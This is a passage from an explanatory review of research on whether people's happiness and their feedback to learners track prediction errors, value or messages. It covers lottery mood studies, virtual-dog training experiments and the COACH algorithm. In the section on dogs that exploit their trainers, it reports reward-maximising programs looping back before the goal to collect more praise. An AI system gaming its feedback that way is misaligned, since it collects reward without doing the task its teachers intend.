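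With her weights this is 8 × payout − 4 × EV, so she subtracts half of what she expected from the payout. The £3 adds 20 points when the alternative was losing £1, but only 16 when it was winning £1. If w₂ were zero, her rating would follow prediction errors alone. If w₂ and w₃ were equal, the expectation would cancel and she would be reporting her recent payouts. Rutledge and colleagues found that both weights were positive and that w₂ was smaller than w₃, so people's ratings fell between these two cases, as in Gershman's mixture of value and surprise.

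Eldar and colleagues point out that the expected value could also reflect a surprise, because being offered a good gamble is good news. Someone who expects nothing and is then offered the third gamble has an error of +£1 at the offer and +£2 at the payout. These errors add up to the whole £3 payout because the expected value cancels in the sum, as the forecasts along the dog's route did. So unequal weights could mean that people report a blend of value and surprise, or that they report only surprises but care less about the offer than about the result, and both explanations lead to the same equation.

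In a further experiment, 21 people saw the results of only half their gambles. For the rest, the screen showed only that the outcome had been added to their total. Gambles with a higher expected value made people happier when they never learned the result. When they did learn it, their happiness rose with the payout and fell with the expected value, which is the best evidence here for a comparison with expectation. However, the improvement in fit was modest: the model explained a median of 43% of the variation, compared with 39% for a version that used payouts instead of prediction errors.

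The same pattern appeared among 18,420 people who played a short version on their phones, even in each person's first rating. *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being* (2021), an independent, preregistered replication, mostly confirmed the 2014 results.

### Winning, or winning a lot

The gambles always had a 50% chance of success, so a bigger surprise meant more money. Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, separated the chance of winning from the size of the prize. In their task, 75 people bet on races between two cars. Before each race, the screen showed how many points each car would earn them if it won. These amounts changed at random and were unrelated to which car was faster. Players had to learn that from earlier races. In a stable block of 80 races, the better car won 80% of the time. In a volatile block,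 also 80 races, the two cars swapped their chances of winning every 20 races. Players rated their happiness after every three or four races.

Suppose a player thinks her car has a 70% chance of winning, and it wins. Her prediction error about winning is 1 − 0.7 = +0.3, whatever the prize. Her prediction error about the reward is 10 − 7 = +3 points if the prize was 10, and 80 − 56 = +24 if it was 80. If happiness follows reward errors, the larger prize should please her eight times as much.

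| What the model uses to explain happiness | Variation explained, stable | Variation explained, volatile |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of winning, and error about winning | 58% | 62% |
| Wins and losses only | 57% | 63% |
| Error about winning only | 50% | 44% |
| Expected value, and error about reward | 43% | 48% |
| Error about reward only | 38% | 39% |

Models based on errors about winning fit mood ratings better than models based on errors about reward, with or without an expectation term. The fairest comparisons are between models with the same number of terms, because the extra term accounts for some of the gap between the top and bottom rows.

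The players did pay attention to the prizes when they chose a car. When the less likely winner was the better bet because of its prize, they chose it 61% of the time in the stable block and 76% in the volatile one. Blain and Rutledge conclude that happiness follows what people need to learn. The prize was on the screen, so there was nothing to learn about it. It may instead be that people don't get very excited about points, though the number of points did affect the happiness of the phone players in 2014.

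If trainers react the same way, an owner's "good dog" might depend on whether the dog chose the right path and how likely that seemed, and much less on how many tulips were at stake.

### Surprise, or just winning

The second row of the table is a problem for this interpretation. A model that knows only whether the player won or lost each race, and nothing about what she expected, does about as well as the best model. To see why, take the best model's formula for a single race, where P is the player's estimate of her car's chance and the outcome is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss:

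w_P × (P − 0.5) + w_E × (outcome − P)

The average weights w_P and w_E were 0.74 and 1.32 in the stable block, and 0.94 and 1.14 in the volatile one. Applied to these averages, the same rearrangement as before implies that players subtracted about 44% of their expectation in the stable block and about 18% in the volatile one. At 0% the formula would depend only on wins and losses, so expectation has little effect in the volatile block.

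Blain and Rutledge also looked at the variation in happiness that the win-and-loss model did not explain. If expectations matter, players should be a little less happy than the model predicts when they had thought a win was likely. This happened in the stable block, but the average correlation was only −0.06. In the volatile block it was −0.02 and not significant.

Losses seemed to affect happiness more than wins did, particularly in the stable block. This is weak evidence that expectations mattered, although people who usually win should find a loss more surprising. Every race was either a win or a loss, so after the first few races, giving losses more weight has almost the same effect on the predicted ratings as lowering the baseline. A constant expectation would also be indistinguishable from a change in the baseline. Surprise can therefore be detected only through changes in expectation,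 and those changes had little apparent effect on the ratings here.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that happiness followed winning more than the size of the prize, but weak evidence that it followed surprise.

### A failed replication and a successful one

*Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of mood* (Carrillo, Benhamou and colleagues, August 2026) is a more serious challenge. The researchers asked people to rate their mood after every trial of a lottery like the 2014 one, a general-knowledge quiz or a set of puzzles. Any of the puzzle answers could be logical, so the researchers could decide the feedback in advance while players thought they had earned it. The model that best explained the ratings across all three tasks used the feedback but not expectations.

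Carrillo and colleagues say they have no robust explanation for this. In the quiz and the puzzles, they could measure expectations only roughly, from other people's success rates and from players' confidence. That can't explain the lottery result, because the odds were known. But the lottery hardly affected people's moods. The average correlation between mood and the last three payouts was 0.08, and for 46% of players the chosen model did no better than a straight-line trend over time. A small effect of expectation would be hard to find in such data.

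The tasks also placed an unrelated economic choice between the feedback and the mood rating. Carrillo and colleagues think this is the most plausible reason for the difference, apart from a possible lack of statistical power. If they are right, the comparison with expectation may fade quickly or disappear when people think about something else. A trainer who reacts at once might then report more surprise than a rater who fills in a form later.

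The following month, *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported results from 1,142 people who had done a gambling task much closer to the original. Prediction errors had a larger weight than expected values in all four groups, including one of 116 patients with depression, anxiety or bipolar disorder. By the rearrangement above, this means that every group subtracted part of its expectation. The effect therefore seems real in the original kind of task, although it may disappear with small changes to the procedure.

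### Depression, dopamine and exam results

People also differ in their baseline mood and in how strongly they react to a surprise. Rutledge, Moutoussis and colleagues (2017), in *Association of Neural and Emotional Impacts of Reward Prediction Errors*, compared 54 people with depression and 20 without. Both groups reacted about equally strongly to prediction errors, but people with worse symptoms had a lower baseline mood. A phone study of 1,833 people also found a lower baseline mood and no weakening of the reaction. Hur, Heffner and colleagues (2024), in *Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms*, found the same link between symptoms and baseline mood in two further samples.

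Wang and colleagues suspected that depression and anxiety, which often occur together, were masking each other's effects. They used questionnaires to separate shared symptoms from those specific to each condition. People with more depression-specific symptoms reacted less to prediction errors, and those with more anxiety-specific symptoms reacted more. The anxiety result was clear only after they pooled 1,026 people from three samples, and it did not appear in the patients. All these correlations were small.

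Two raters who agree about a dog could still give it different marks because one has a lower baseline or a weaker reaction. Carrillo and colleagues found that people's baselines and sensitivity to feedback were fairly stable over two weeks in the quiz and the puzzles, so an experimenter could measure both for each rater and adjust for them.

If dopamine links prediction errors to mood, a drug that raises dopamine might change how people feel about outcomes. L-DOPA, which the brain converts into dopamine, did not improve healthy volunteers' mood at either of two doses in Liggins, Pihl and colleagues (2012), *The Dopamine Augmenter L-DOPA Does Not Affect Positive Mood*. But in a gambling experiment with 30 people, summarised by Rutledge (2016), it made people happier about small rewards. Blain and Rutledge add that small rewards then felt about as good as larger ones. They also say that the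 drug affected only the response to rewards, although prediction errors also influenced happiness in that experiment. So L-DOPA seems to change how people feel about getting a reward, but there is no clear sign that it changes how much of their expectation they subtract from it.

The 2014 brain scans also do not establish a causal link. Activity in the striatum before a rating varied with expected values and prediction errors, much as the ratings did, but a test of whether this activity linked outcomes to ratings was not significant.

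Outside the laboratory, outcomes matter more to people, but their expectations are harder to measure. Blain and Rutledge cite Villano and colleagues (2020), who found that students' emotions after an exam were more strongly linked to prediction errors than to the grades. They also cite Otto, Fleming and Glimcher (2016), who found that people gamble more after unexpected but unrelated good outcomes, such as surprise wins by local sports teams. That study supports the theory only indirectly, because it measured behaviour rather than mood.

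### Mood as momentum

Eldar and colleagues propose a reason why people's feelings would depend on what they expected, even though what they need is food or money. They suggest that mood summarises whether things are getting better or worse, and that this helps people learn. Suppose an animal expects 10 pieces of fruit from each of three trees, but a sunny spring has raised the yield of every tree to 14. The animal would have to discover the change three times if it learned about each tree separately, but a good mood after the first tree lets it guess that the others have improved too.

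In their model, mood m is a running average of recent prediction errors. The animal adds a multiple f of its mood to each reward before updating its expectation v for that tree:

new m = m + η × ((r − v) − m)

new v = v + η × (r + f × m − v)

Here η is the learning rate. With η = 0.5, f = 1 and a neutral mood at the start, the first tree's error of +4 raises its expected yield to 12 and the animal's mood to 2. At the second tree, the 14 pieces seem like 16, so that tree's expected yield rises to 13. At the third tree, mood is 3 and the expected yield rises to 13.5. Without mood, the second and third trees' expected yields would also be 12 after one visit, further from the correct 14.

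However, a good mood can last too long. When the animal returns to the first tree, its mood is 3.5 and the expectation jumps from 12 to 14.75, which is too high, so the next harvest will be a disappointment. Eldar and colleagues suggest that strong mood swings like this could contribute to bipolar disorder.

After several good runs in a row, a trainer expects more, so an ordinary run should get less praise. But the good runs also put the trainer in a good mood, which should make the same run seem better. If these two effects cancel out, the praise won't change, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that the trainer was reporting value.

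The evidence that mood changes how rewards feel is mixed. Eldar and colleagues describe an experiment in which people won or lost $7 on a wheel of fortune between two games with slot machines. Among those with less stable emotions, winners later preferred the machines they had played after the win, and losers preferred those they had played before the loss. *A mechanistic account of serotonin’s impact on mood* also found that a model with this mood bias best explained people's choices after a wheel-of-fortune draw. But in Carrillo and colleagues' 2026 lottery, quiz and puzzle tasks, the bias varied widely between people and averaged about zero. They think it may matter mostly when people are learning from the outcomes, which their tasks did not require.

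Carrillo and colleagues describe another theory, in which mood tracks the average benefit of a person's actions minus the effort they take, so that the person can judge whether it is worth doing more. Mood in this theory is closer to value than to surprise, because it reflects how good things are rather than whether they are improving.

### Agents that are never satisfied

Comparisons could also be useful because they keep a learner from settling for too little. Dubey and colleagues tested this in simulations. They gave reinforcement learners a reward with three parts:

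f = w₁ × r + w₂ × (r − Q) + w₃ × (r − ρ)

Here r is the task's own reward, Q is the learner's current estimate of the action's value, and ρ is an aspiration level that the designer sets. The researchers searched for the weights and aspiration level that let the learners collect the most r.

Learners that compared rewards with expectations and aspirations learned faster and collected more reward than standard learners in a wide range of environments. If a learner starts with estimates of zero for every action, has an aspiration level of 1 and gets no reward for its first action, comparing that result with the aspiration level lowers the action's estimate below zero, so the learner tries a different action next. A standard learner would still value all actions equally. Comparing rewards with expectations also helped, especially when rewards were rare or moved around.

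If we treat f as the learner's happiness, as Dubey and colleagues do, these successful learners were less happy than the standard ones. They also did badly when the aspiration level was too high, because even a good result then counted as a failure. When many options were almost equally good, comparing them left the learners dissatisfied without improving their performance.

The expectation term looks like a TD error but leaves out the value of the next situation. One step before a reward of 10, a well-trained learner gets r − Q = 0 − 10 = −10, although nothing has gone wrong. Without that value, the predictions don't cancel along a route the way they do with complete TD errors, so the expectation term can change which route earns the most. The designers dealt with this by searching for weights that worked, which a person giving feedback to a dog cannot do.

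### Other people's winnings

Nearly all of these experiments asked people how they felt about their own results. In *Contributions of insula and superior temporal sulcus to interpersonal guilt and responsibility*, participants also saw what a partner won, which puts them a little closer to a trainer's position. Their happiness rose with the partner's rewards, but much less than with their own. Participants' own latest reward explained 16% to 20% of the variation in their happiness, and the partner's explained 5% to 6%.

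The mood that people rated built up over several trials, while a trainer usually means a "good" to apply to one action. A person who watches a partner take a sensible gamble and lose may feel disappointed but still say the gamble was the right choice.

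## Experiments on how people teach, 2015 to 2019

Someone who says a losing gamble was the right choice is judging the decision rather than reporting a mood. To learn what trainers compare a decision with, experimenters have to control what the trainers have already seen the learner do. Several experiments from about 2015 did this with virtual dogs that followed a script regardless of feedback, so people could watch the same step after very different earlier behavior.

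### One step to the left

MacGlashan and colleagues recruited trainers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. The trainers had to teach a dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without walking on the green squares, which were grass. The grid had two rows of five squares. The dog started in the second square of the bottom row, with two grass squares between it and the goal in the bottom right corner. A bad dog walked straight across the grass in three steps. A good dog went up, along the top row and down again in five steps. An alright dog also avoided the grass but took an unnecessary first step to the left, so it needed seven steps.

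The researchers told trainers that earlier training had left their dog bad, alright or good at the task, and showed them examples. After every step, the trainer moved a slider that started in the middle, at "do nothing". One side meant praise and treats, and the other meant a scolding and a mild electric shock. The researchers coded the positions from −50 to 50. Each dog made three trips, behaving as described on the first two and taking the route of an alright dog on the third. The researchers compared the feedback for the first step of the third trip, which was to the left.

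| | Usually bad dog | Usually alright dog | Usually good dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average feedback | +9.8 | −18.3 | −10.8 |
| Median feedback | +24 | −23.5 | −18 |
| If trainers report value | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| If they compare with usual behaviour | +4 | 0 | −4 |
| If they compare with the best route | −4 | −4 | −4 |

The last three rows use the invented values from the flower-bed example (2, 6 and 10), so only their signs and order matter. Trainers of bad dogs were significantly more positive than either of the other groups, which did not differ significantly from each other. MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that feedback depends on the learner's policy. They built a learning algorithm, COACH, on the idea that feedback behaves like an advantage.

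Neither the paper nor co-author Wang's doctoral thesis, *Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Human Language and Evaluative Feedback Through Task Decomposition* (2020), states how many trainers took part. The test result for the alright dogs would need at least about a dozen responses. Judging by how the averages, spreads and test results fit together, each group probably had between 15 and 25 people.

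### What the averages rule out

The change of sign rules out a pure report of value and a pure comparison with the best route, since either would give all three dogs the same score. The value of a step also depends on what the dog does next, but this doesn't explain the result. A usually bad dog that steps left may well turn round and cross the grass, so its step should be worth less, not more, than the same step by a good dog. People might also have used the slider differently after watching a bad dog, but this is less likely than with marks out of ten, because a shock is a punishment whatever the dog did before.

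If trainers judge a dog against its usual behaviour, that explains the sign of the feedback for the bad and good dogs but not for the alright dog. The alright dog did what it always did, so it should have scored about zero, but it got the lowest average of the three. If the group had 20 trainers, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −30 to −7, so the average was probably not below zero by chance.

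The good dog should have received the harshest feedback, but on average its feedback was milder than the alright dog's. This failure of the prediction is less certain, because with 20 trainers per group, the data would be compatible with anything from 7 points harsher to 22 points milder.

Trainers may have been mixing baselines, but only if they did not see the three routes as evenly spaced in value. With even spacing, as in the table, any weighted mixture of the bottom three rows puts the alright dog halfway between the other two, at about −0.5, and the actual figure was −18.3. Trainers had no reason to space the routes evenly. They had strict instructions about the grass, and two extra steps may have seemed minor compared with trampling it.

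Suppose a trainer takes off 15 points for any route that isn't the best, adds 25 when a dog that always crosses the grass avoids it, and takes off another 3 when a dog adds two steps to its usual route. The three dogs then get +10, −15 and −18. The first two scores are close to the real averages. The third is 7 points below the real average, which could be chance in a group this small. These numbers were picked to fit, so the match isn't evidence for a mixture, but a fixed standard with extra credit for improvement could produce these results.

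Different trainers may also have used different baselines. The median of +24 means that about half the trainers of bad dogs gave at least that much, so the other half must have averaged below about −4 to bring the mean down to +9.8. Perhaps some trainers were pleased that the dog had kept off the grass, while others objected to the wasted step. The group average can be the same whether each trainer blends two baselines or uses only one.

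### Impatience, leniency and labels

By the third trip, the trainers of an alright dog had responded to the same step twice, and the dog had ignored them. Wang suggests that trainers become disappointed with a learner that stays at the same level, and start to withhold praise or punish behaviour they used to accept. They would then be comparing the dog with what it should have learned by now. If a dog's behaviour is worth 6 and the trainer expects it to reach 8 by the third attempt, another 6 gets feedback of −2.

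The feedback from the first two trips would help to check this, but the published results cover only the third. A score of about −18 from the start would suggest a fixed standard, and a gradual fall from zero to −18 would suggest impatience.

Impatience doesn't explain why trainers were lenient with the good dog, if they were. They may have seen the step as a slip by a dog that knew the way, much as Cobot's satisfied users stopped punishing occasional mistakes. Two good trips may also have put the trainers in a good mood.

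It is also unclear which part of the history mattered. Trainers heard a label, watched examples and then saw two trips, all of which could have shifted their feedback in the same direction. The label alone might have lowered their standard, since "good" can mean "good for a bad dog". The two trips might have affected feedback through simple contrast, without trainers forecasting anything.

The accounts also differ on which examples trainers saw. MacGlashan and colleagues say trainers saw all three kinds of behaviour, while Wang says they saw only their own dog's. If MacGlashan and colleagues are right, every trainer had watched the best route before training began, which would make it easier to hold every dog to the same standard. If Wang is right, they had to work out the best route from a ten-square grid, which isn't hard.

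Finally, trainers may have praised the bad dog deliberately, to teach it. Professional animal trainers learn to reward a rough version of the behaviour they want, then stop rewarding it once the learner can do better. MacGlashan and colleagues note that behaviour analysts consider this kind of feedback essential. Someone who trains this way could praise a bad dog's detour without being surprised by it.

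### The garden path

Mark Ho, who also worked on the virtual-dog study, had been testing this idea with Michael Littman, Fiery Cushman and Joseph Austerweil. They asked what kind of learner people's feedback would teach. In their task, a dog had to get from the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid to a house in the top right. A path ran up the left side and along the top, and the other four squares were garden, so the correct route was up, up, right, right.

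Ho and colleagues compared two learners. One is a reward-maximiser, like the far-sighted robots in the maze experiment. The other treats each signal as a clue to the behaviour the teacher wants. It starts with a list of possible policies and updates their probabilities:

P(policy | all feedback) ∝ P(policy) × P(signal 1 | policy) × P(signal 2 | policy) × …

Praise for going up makes every policy that goes up from that square more likely. This is similar to Advise, except that the learner weighs complete policies instead of single actions.

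In the first experiment, 39 people each saw 24 different dogs take one step each. Together these steps covered every possible move, so the experimenters could add up the feedback a dog would collect on any route. One such route goes up, up and right along the path, then down through the garden and back to the start. If a teacher praises the four steps that follow the path or leave the garden (+0.5 each) and scolds the two in the garden (−0.5 each), the dog receives net feedback of +1 on every lap. In the experiment, the average net feedback for this lap was +1.20.

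The participants should have seen the problem, because 35 of the 39 said a dog would prefer two scoldings and four praises to no feedback. By their own judgments of what dogs like, 36 of the 39 had created at least one loop that a reward-maximising dog would rather walk than go into the house.

The loop is also evidence about whether feedback reports surprise. Each dog was new, so the trainer had no past behavior to compare it with. A trainer who expected random wandering would praise good steps and scold bad ones, as would a teacher using feedback to send messages. But if feedback reported complete prediction errors from a fixed forecast, it would sum to zero over a lap. The slider allowed this, since two shocks at −1 each would have offset four ordinary praises, but most people punished the garden steps too mildly to cancel their praise.

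Feedback averaged −0.03 over all 24 steps, unlike the surplus of praise in the kitchen game, so a dislike of punishing doesn't explain the loops. In a follow-up with 80 people, half could only touch, feed or shock the dog, and half could only speak to it. Such loops were created by 36 of the 40 people in the first group and 35 of the 40 in the second, so the result didn't depend on treating a biscuit as a reward and a scolding as a comment.

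### How many people fit each model

These results are much stronger evidence against the reward-maximising model than for the message model. When Ho and colleagues grouped the 39 people by their pattern of feedback, 15 praised right steps and punished wrong ones, as the message model predicts. Another 16 praised any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, and punished any step into the garden. The remaining eight fell into smaller groups. An earlier analysis in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* split 39 people into groups of 17, 17 and 5, and found only one person whose feedback suited a reward-maximiser.

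Neither model easily explains the second large group. Eleven of its 16 members mentioned the house when they described the goal, so most had understood the task. They may have wanted to teach "stay on the path" first and the direction later. They may also have been reporting whether a square was acceptable, which is closer to reporting value on a fixed and rather coarse scale than to indicating the right action.

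Human trainers may accept more than one good answer. In *Policy Shaping with Human Teachers*, 26 people criticised the moves of an agent in a Pac-Man game. The agent learned more from their feedback than from a program that compared each move with one known winning policy, possibly because people didn't discourage other ways of winning. How useful the feedback was also depended on the instructions people received and on how the agent interpreted silence.

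### Praise after the dog has learned

In the next two experiments, each trainer had a single dog that improved over several "days", whatever the trainer did. This design can show whether praise changes as good behaviour becomes routine.

In the first experiment, 37 people trained a dog that was perfect on days 6 and 7 and walked the garden loop on day 8. People still gave the loop +0.67 on average. In the second, 41 people trained a dog that was perfect for seven days before it walked the loop. They gave the loop only +0.19, which was not significantly different from zero. Their praise for correct steps along the path had fallen steadily, but on the day of the loop it was still about 0.43, close to an ordinary "good dog".

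A trainer who reports surprise should have been giving almost no feedback by then. Trainers' daily ratings of the dog's ability closely tracked its real ability, with an average correlation above 0.9 in both experiments, so outdated expectations are unlikely to explain why they kept praising it.

The simple message model has the opposite problem, because if praise means only "that was the right step", it shouldn't fade at all. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* suggests extending the model so that the teacher also considers what the learner has learned so far. The decline could also come from boredom, or from a change in the baseline that the trainer only partly subtracts. At the average rate of decline, about 0.05 per day, praise would have taken roughly nine more days to reach zero, if it ever did.

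### Dogs that exploit their trainers

In the last three experiments, the learner responded to the feedback. Each experiment had 180 participants, who trained one of six programs for ten days. Four programs maximised reward and two treated feedback as clues. The third experiment replaced the dog with Alex, a muddy four-year-old who had to reach the bathroom without crossing a white carpet.

People taught all the programs to stay on the path. But the reward-maximisers often turned back before reaching the house to collect more praise, and the programs that interpreted feedback as clues were much more likely to learn the whole task. All six programs could learn the whole task, however, from simulated teachers who gave a large reward at the house, nothing for steps along the path, and punishments for mistakes.

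The trainers could have done the same, or punished turning back more heavily. Ho and colleagues found no sign that trainers reduced their praise for correct steps more when the learner was exploiting it. In the first of the three experiments, trainers even gave slightly more praise to programs that planned ahead, which were better equipped to find loops that earned more praise than punishment, than to programs that learned by trial and error.

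This is the best evidence that people don't design feedback as an incentive, because they kept giving it when they could see it failing. It is weaker evidence about surprise. If feedback reports surprise, praise for a dog's forward steps should fade as its trips back and forth along the path become predictable. But all six kinds of learner came to walk the path regularly, so the trainers' expectations for those steps may not have differed much between learners.

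### Feedback as a message

Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Social is special*, explain why it could make sense to teach like this. A person who wants honey can find the route to it by trial and error, but a teacher may already know the way. If the learner treats praise for the first step as a reward, the step is worth taking only while the praise lasts. If the learner treats the praise as information about value, they can infer that the step leads somewhere good, look for the rest of the route, and keep using it after the teacher has gone.

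One of their examples is a father who praises his daughter for sharing her toys. He wants her to share even when he isn't watching. He may want her to discover that sharing leads to friendship, or to start caring about fairness for its own sake. Either way, he praises her to change what she thinks or wants, not to have her accumulate praise.

Teaching through incentives is also more work. A trainer who gives a pigeon food for each step towards a button must punish every detour that would otherwise earn food. If the pigeon treats the food as a message, one reward can be enough to suggest that the button is worth reaching. But the learner then has to work out what the teacher means, and Ho and colleagues think this may explain why animals rarely teach each other with rewards and punishments.

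People seem to use punishment to communicate too. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments in which people expected a harmless punishment with a clear meaning to work as well as a harmful one, and in some situations preferred it. People also looked for the message in a punishment, and expected learning to depend on how easy the message was to infer. These experiments tested people's expectations about punishment, which may differ from its actual effects. Ho and colleagues cite related work in which people who punished someone for wronging them were satisfied only if the offender showed that they understood why they had been punished.

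These findings don't settle what the feedback means. A teacher who says "good" could mean that an action is valuable, correct, or better than usual. The virtual-dog experiment is evidence against "correct" in its strictest sense. The step to the left was wrong for every dog, so a teacher who only marks actions right or wrong should have scolded all three. If trainers were sending the bad dog a message, it was closer to "that's an improvement".

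Learners seem to know that feedback can depend on the teacher's expectations. Ho and colleagues describe experiments by Wulf-Uwe Meyer and others on the "praise/criticism paradox". Learners usually took praise well and criticism badly, but this reversed when they believed the teacher knew their ability. They then took praise for an ordinary result as a sign that the teacher had expected little, and criticism as a sign that the teacher thought they could do better. In effect, they were inferring the teacher's baseline from the feedback, which is possible only if they assume the teacher is using one.

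### Telling surprise from communication

A trainer could easily give feedback that both reflects surprise relative to expectation and is meant to communicate something to the learner. Still, a trainer who simply reacts to a surprise should behave differently in some situations from one who tells the learner something useful. The table lists prediction errors and advantages separately because they can differ on a single run.

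| Change in the experiment | Prediction error | Advantage | Message to the learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good choice turns out badly through bad luck | Scolding | Praise as before | Praise as before |
| The trainer sees a preview of the run | Feedback fades | No change | No change |
| A bad habit continues for weeks | Feedback fades | Feedback fades | Scolding continues |
| The learner can no longer hear the trainer | No change | No change | Feedback stops |

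Luck alone can't distinguish a trainer who reports advantages from a careful teacher, because both ignore it. The preview changes what the trainer expects but not what the dog needs to be told. Similarly, when a bad habit continues for weeks, the trainer comes to expect it, but the dog still needs correcting. The last row is the only one that removes the reason to send a message while keeping expectations the same.

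Each row has complications. Continued scolding for a bad habit and the −18.3 for the alright dog would also fit a trainer who reports value on a fixed scale. People shout at football on television, so surprise can produce feedback without a listener. An experimenter who requires a response after every step would have to make "do nothing" feel like a normal answer.

None of these experiments separated the three explanations. MacGlashan and colleagues changed the dog's habit, the trainer's forecast and the dog's need for correction together. When a bad dog leaves its usual route, the move is surprising, better than the dog's average and in need of encouragement, so all three explanations predict praise. Ho and colleagues compared feedback as a message with feedback as an incentive, but did not test surprise. Their dogs also became more predictable as they improved, while running out of things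 to learn.

A small but informative extension of the virtual-dog experiment would show half of the trainers a preview of the last trip before they gave feedback on it. A preview is probably more reliable than a verbal warning, because expectations may need experience before they affect a judgment. Trainers of bad dogs gave feedback that was 28 points more positive than that of trainers of alright dogs. If a preview halved that difference, an experiment with about 40 trainers of bad dogs in each condition would detect the change about 80% of the time.

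## Algorithms that treat feedback as an advantage, from 2017

A program can learn from trainers' praise without information about why they praised an action, as long as it uses the praise in a suitable way. MacGlashan and colleagues published COACH (convergent actor-critic by humans) alongside the virtual-dog experiment. COACH treats each feedback signal as an advantage, so praise makes an action more likely and silence leaves the policy unchanged.

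### Replacing the critic with a person

In an ordinary actor-critic program, the actor uses the critic's TD error as an estimate of the advantage. If a trainer's feedback equals the advantage on average, the program doesn't need a critic, and COACH puts the feedback f where the TD error used to be:

change in θ = α × f × ∇ log π(a|s)

Here θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, and α is the learning rate. The gradient ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction in which to change θ to make action a more likely in situation s.

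In the simplest case, the dog has a numerical preference for each route and takes each route with probability proportional to e raised to that preference. Suppose it runs through the flower bed 80% of the time and takes the detour the other 20%, so V is 2.8. One day it takes the detour, and the owner gives feedback of 6 − 2.8 = +3.2. With α = 0.1, the preference for the detour rises by 0.1 × 3.2 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.256, and the preference for the flower bed falls by the same amount. The probability of the detour rises from 20% to about 29%.

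Real trainers react 0.2 to 0.8 seconds late and often say nothing. COACH therefore applies each signal to an eligibility trace e, which is a fading record of recent actions:

e ← λe + ∇ log π for the action taken d steps ago

change in θ = α × f × e

The delay d skips actions too recent for the trainer to have reacted to, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly credit fades for older actions. MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH on a robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds, with d = 6, so the newest action to get credit was 0.2 seconds old. With λ = 0.95, an action 0.8 seconds old got about 40% as much credit as that one. For strong praise they used λ = 0.9999, so credit took almost four minutes to fade by half and the trainer could reward a long sequence of actions at once.

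### Praise that turns into blame

An advantage signal fades as a habit forms and can turn from praise into blame, as in the earlier detour example. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that the signal also scales praise to the size of the improvement. The table gives the advantages for a dog that sometimes takes each route but changes which one it favours.

| What the dog usually does | V | Flower bed | Detour | Wall path |
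|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flower bed 90%, others 5% each | 2.6 | −0.6 | +3.4 | +7.4 |
| Detour 80%, others 10% each | 6 | −4 | 0 | +4 |
| Wall path 90%, others 5% each | 9.4 | −7.4 | −3.4 | +0.6 |

Praise for the wall path shrinks from 7.4 to 0.6 as the dog adopts it. When the dog still favours the flower bed, the wall path gets more than twice as much praise as the detour because it is a bigger improvement. Feedback for the detour falls from +3.4 to −3.4, although the detour is worth 6 throughout. If we weight each advantage by how often the dog takes that route, every row averages zero.

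### Why a wrong expectation does little harm

An owner can't know V exactly. Suppose they subtract some other baseline b, which may be wrong but is the same for every route from the back door. The average update is then

Σ π(a) × (Q(a) − b) × ∇ log π(a)

where Σ adds up the routes. Since π(a) × ∇ log π(a) is just ∇π(a), this equals

Σ Q(a) × ∇π(a) − b × Σ ∇π(a)

The probabilities add up to 1 however the policy changes, so their gradients add up to zero. The term with the baseline b therefore vanishes, and the baseline doesn't affect the average update.

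In one example, the wall path is closed and the dog is equally likely to choose the detour or the flower bed. The table shows how its preference for the detour changes after one run, with α = 1.

| Owner's baseline | After the detour | After the flower bed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +3 | −1 | +1 |
| 4 (correct) | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 10 | −2 | +4 | +1 |

The average is the same in every row, even for an owner who expects 10 and scolds both routes. But with either wrong baseline, half of the runs push the dog the wrong way, so it needs smaller steps and more practice. An owner whose expectations lag behind the dog's progress is also using a wrong b, which slows the dog's learning but doesn't change its average direction.

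That is true of the average update, but an unlucky learner can commit to a bad action before its updates average out. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) simulated learners with two actions, worth 1 and 0, and a baseline of −1, so that both actions got positive feedback. Depending on the size of the learning steps, 5%, 14% or 22% of the learners ended up stuck on the worse action. Positive feedback made them more likely to repeat whatever they had just done, which earned more positive feedback. A high baseline instead keeps the learner trying alternatives.

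These learners used the natural gradient, which takes much larger steps after rare actions than COACH does, so COACH is probably at less risk of committing hastily. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that learners of this type find the best policy if they use V as the baseline. It attributes this mainly to the baseline preventing hasty commitment, and less to it reducing noise.

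An encouraging trainer has a low baseline in this sense, and most trainers praise more than they punish. The learner's appearance might lower the baseline further. In *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025) asked 14 people to judge recordings of a robot arm with either a cute face or a plainer one. Participants gave the cute robot 2.65 times as much praise as criticism and the plainer one 1.71 times as much, though the difference just missed statistical significance.

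### When the trainer gets used to each route separately

The proof requires b to be the same for every action in a given situation. Suppose the owner has watched the dog take the wall path for weeks and expects exactly 10 from it, so the owner gives that path 10 − 10 = 0. The dog then squeezes through the neighbour's hedge, a route worth 4. The owner has never seen the dog do this, expects 0 from it, and gives 4 − 0 = +4.

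If the dog takes the hedge 10% of the time and the wall path otherwise, its preference for the hedge changes by 0.1 × 4 × 0.9 = +0.36 on average (again with α = 1). It drifts towards the worse route because familiar good behaviour gets no reward here, while novel behaviour does. With any baseline shared by both routes, the average change would be −0.54.

The harm comes from the owner being more used to one route than another. If the owner always subtracted half of each route's value, the wall path would earn 5 and the hedge 2, and the dog would still learn to prefer the wall path.

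A learner can create the same problem by combining old feedback with new, even when the trainer's baseline is the same for every route on any given day. The detour earned +4 when the dog was bad, and the wall path earns 0 now that the dog is good. A learner that picks the route with the higher label goes back to the detour. The table shows a dog that averages its feedback for each route, with an owner who expects whatever the dog did last time. The dog explores on runs 1 and 3.

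| Run | Route | Owner expects | Feedback | Detour's average | Wall path's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detour | 2 | +4 | 4 | |
| 2 | Detour | 6 | 0 | 2 | |
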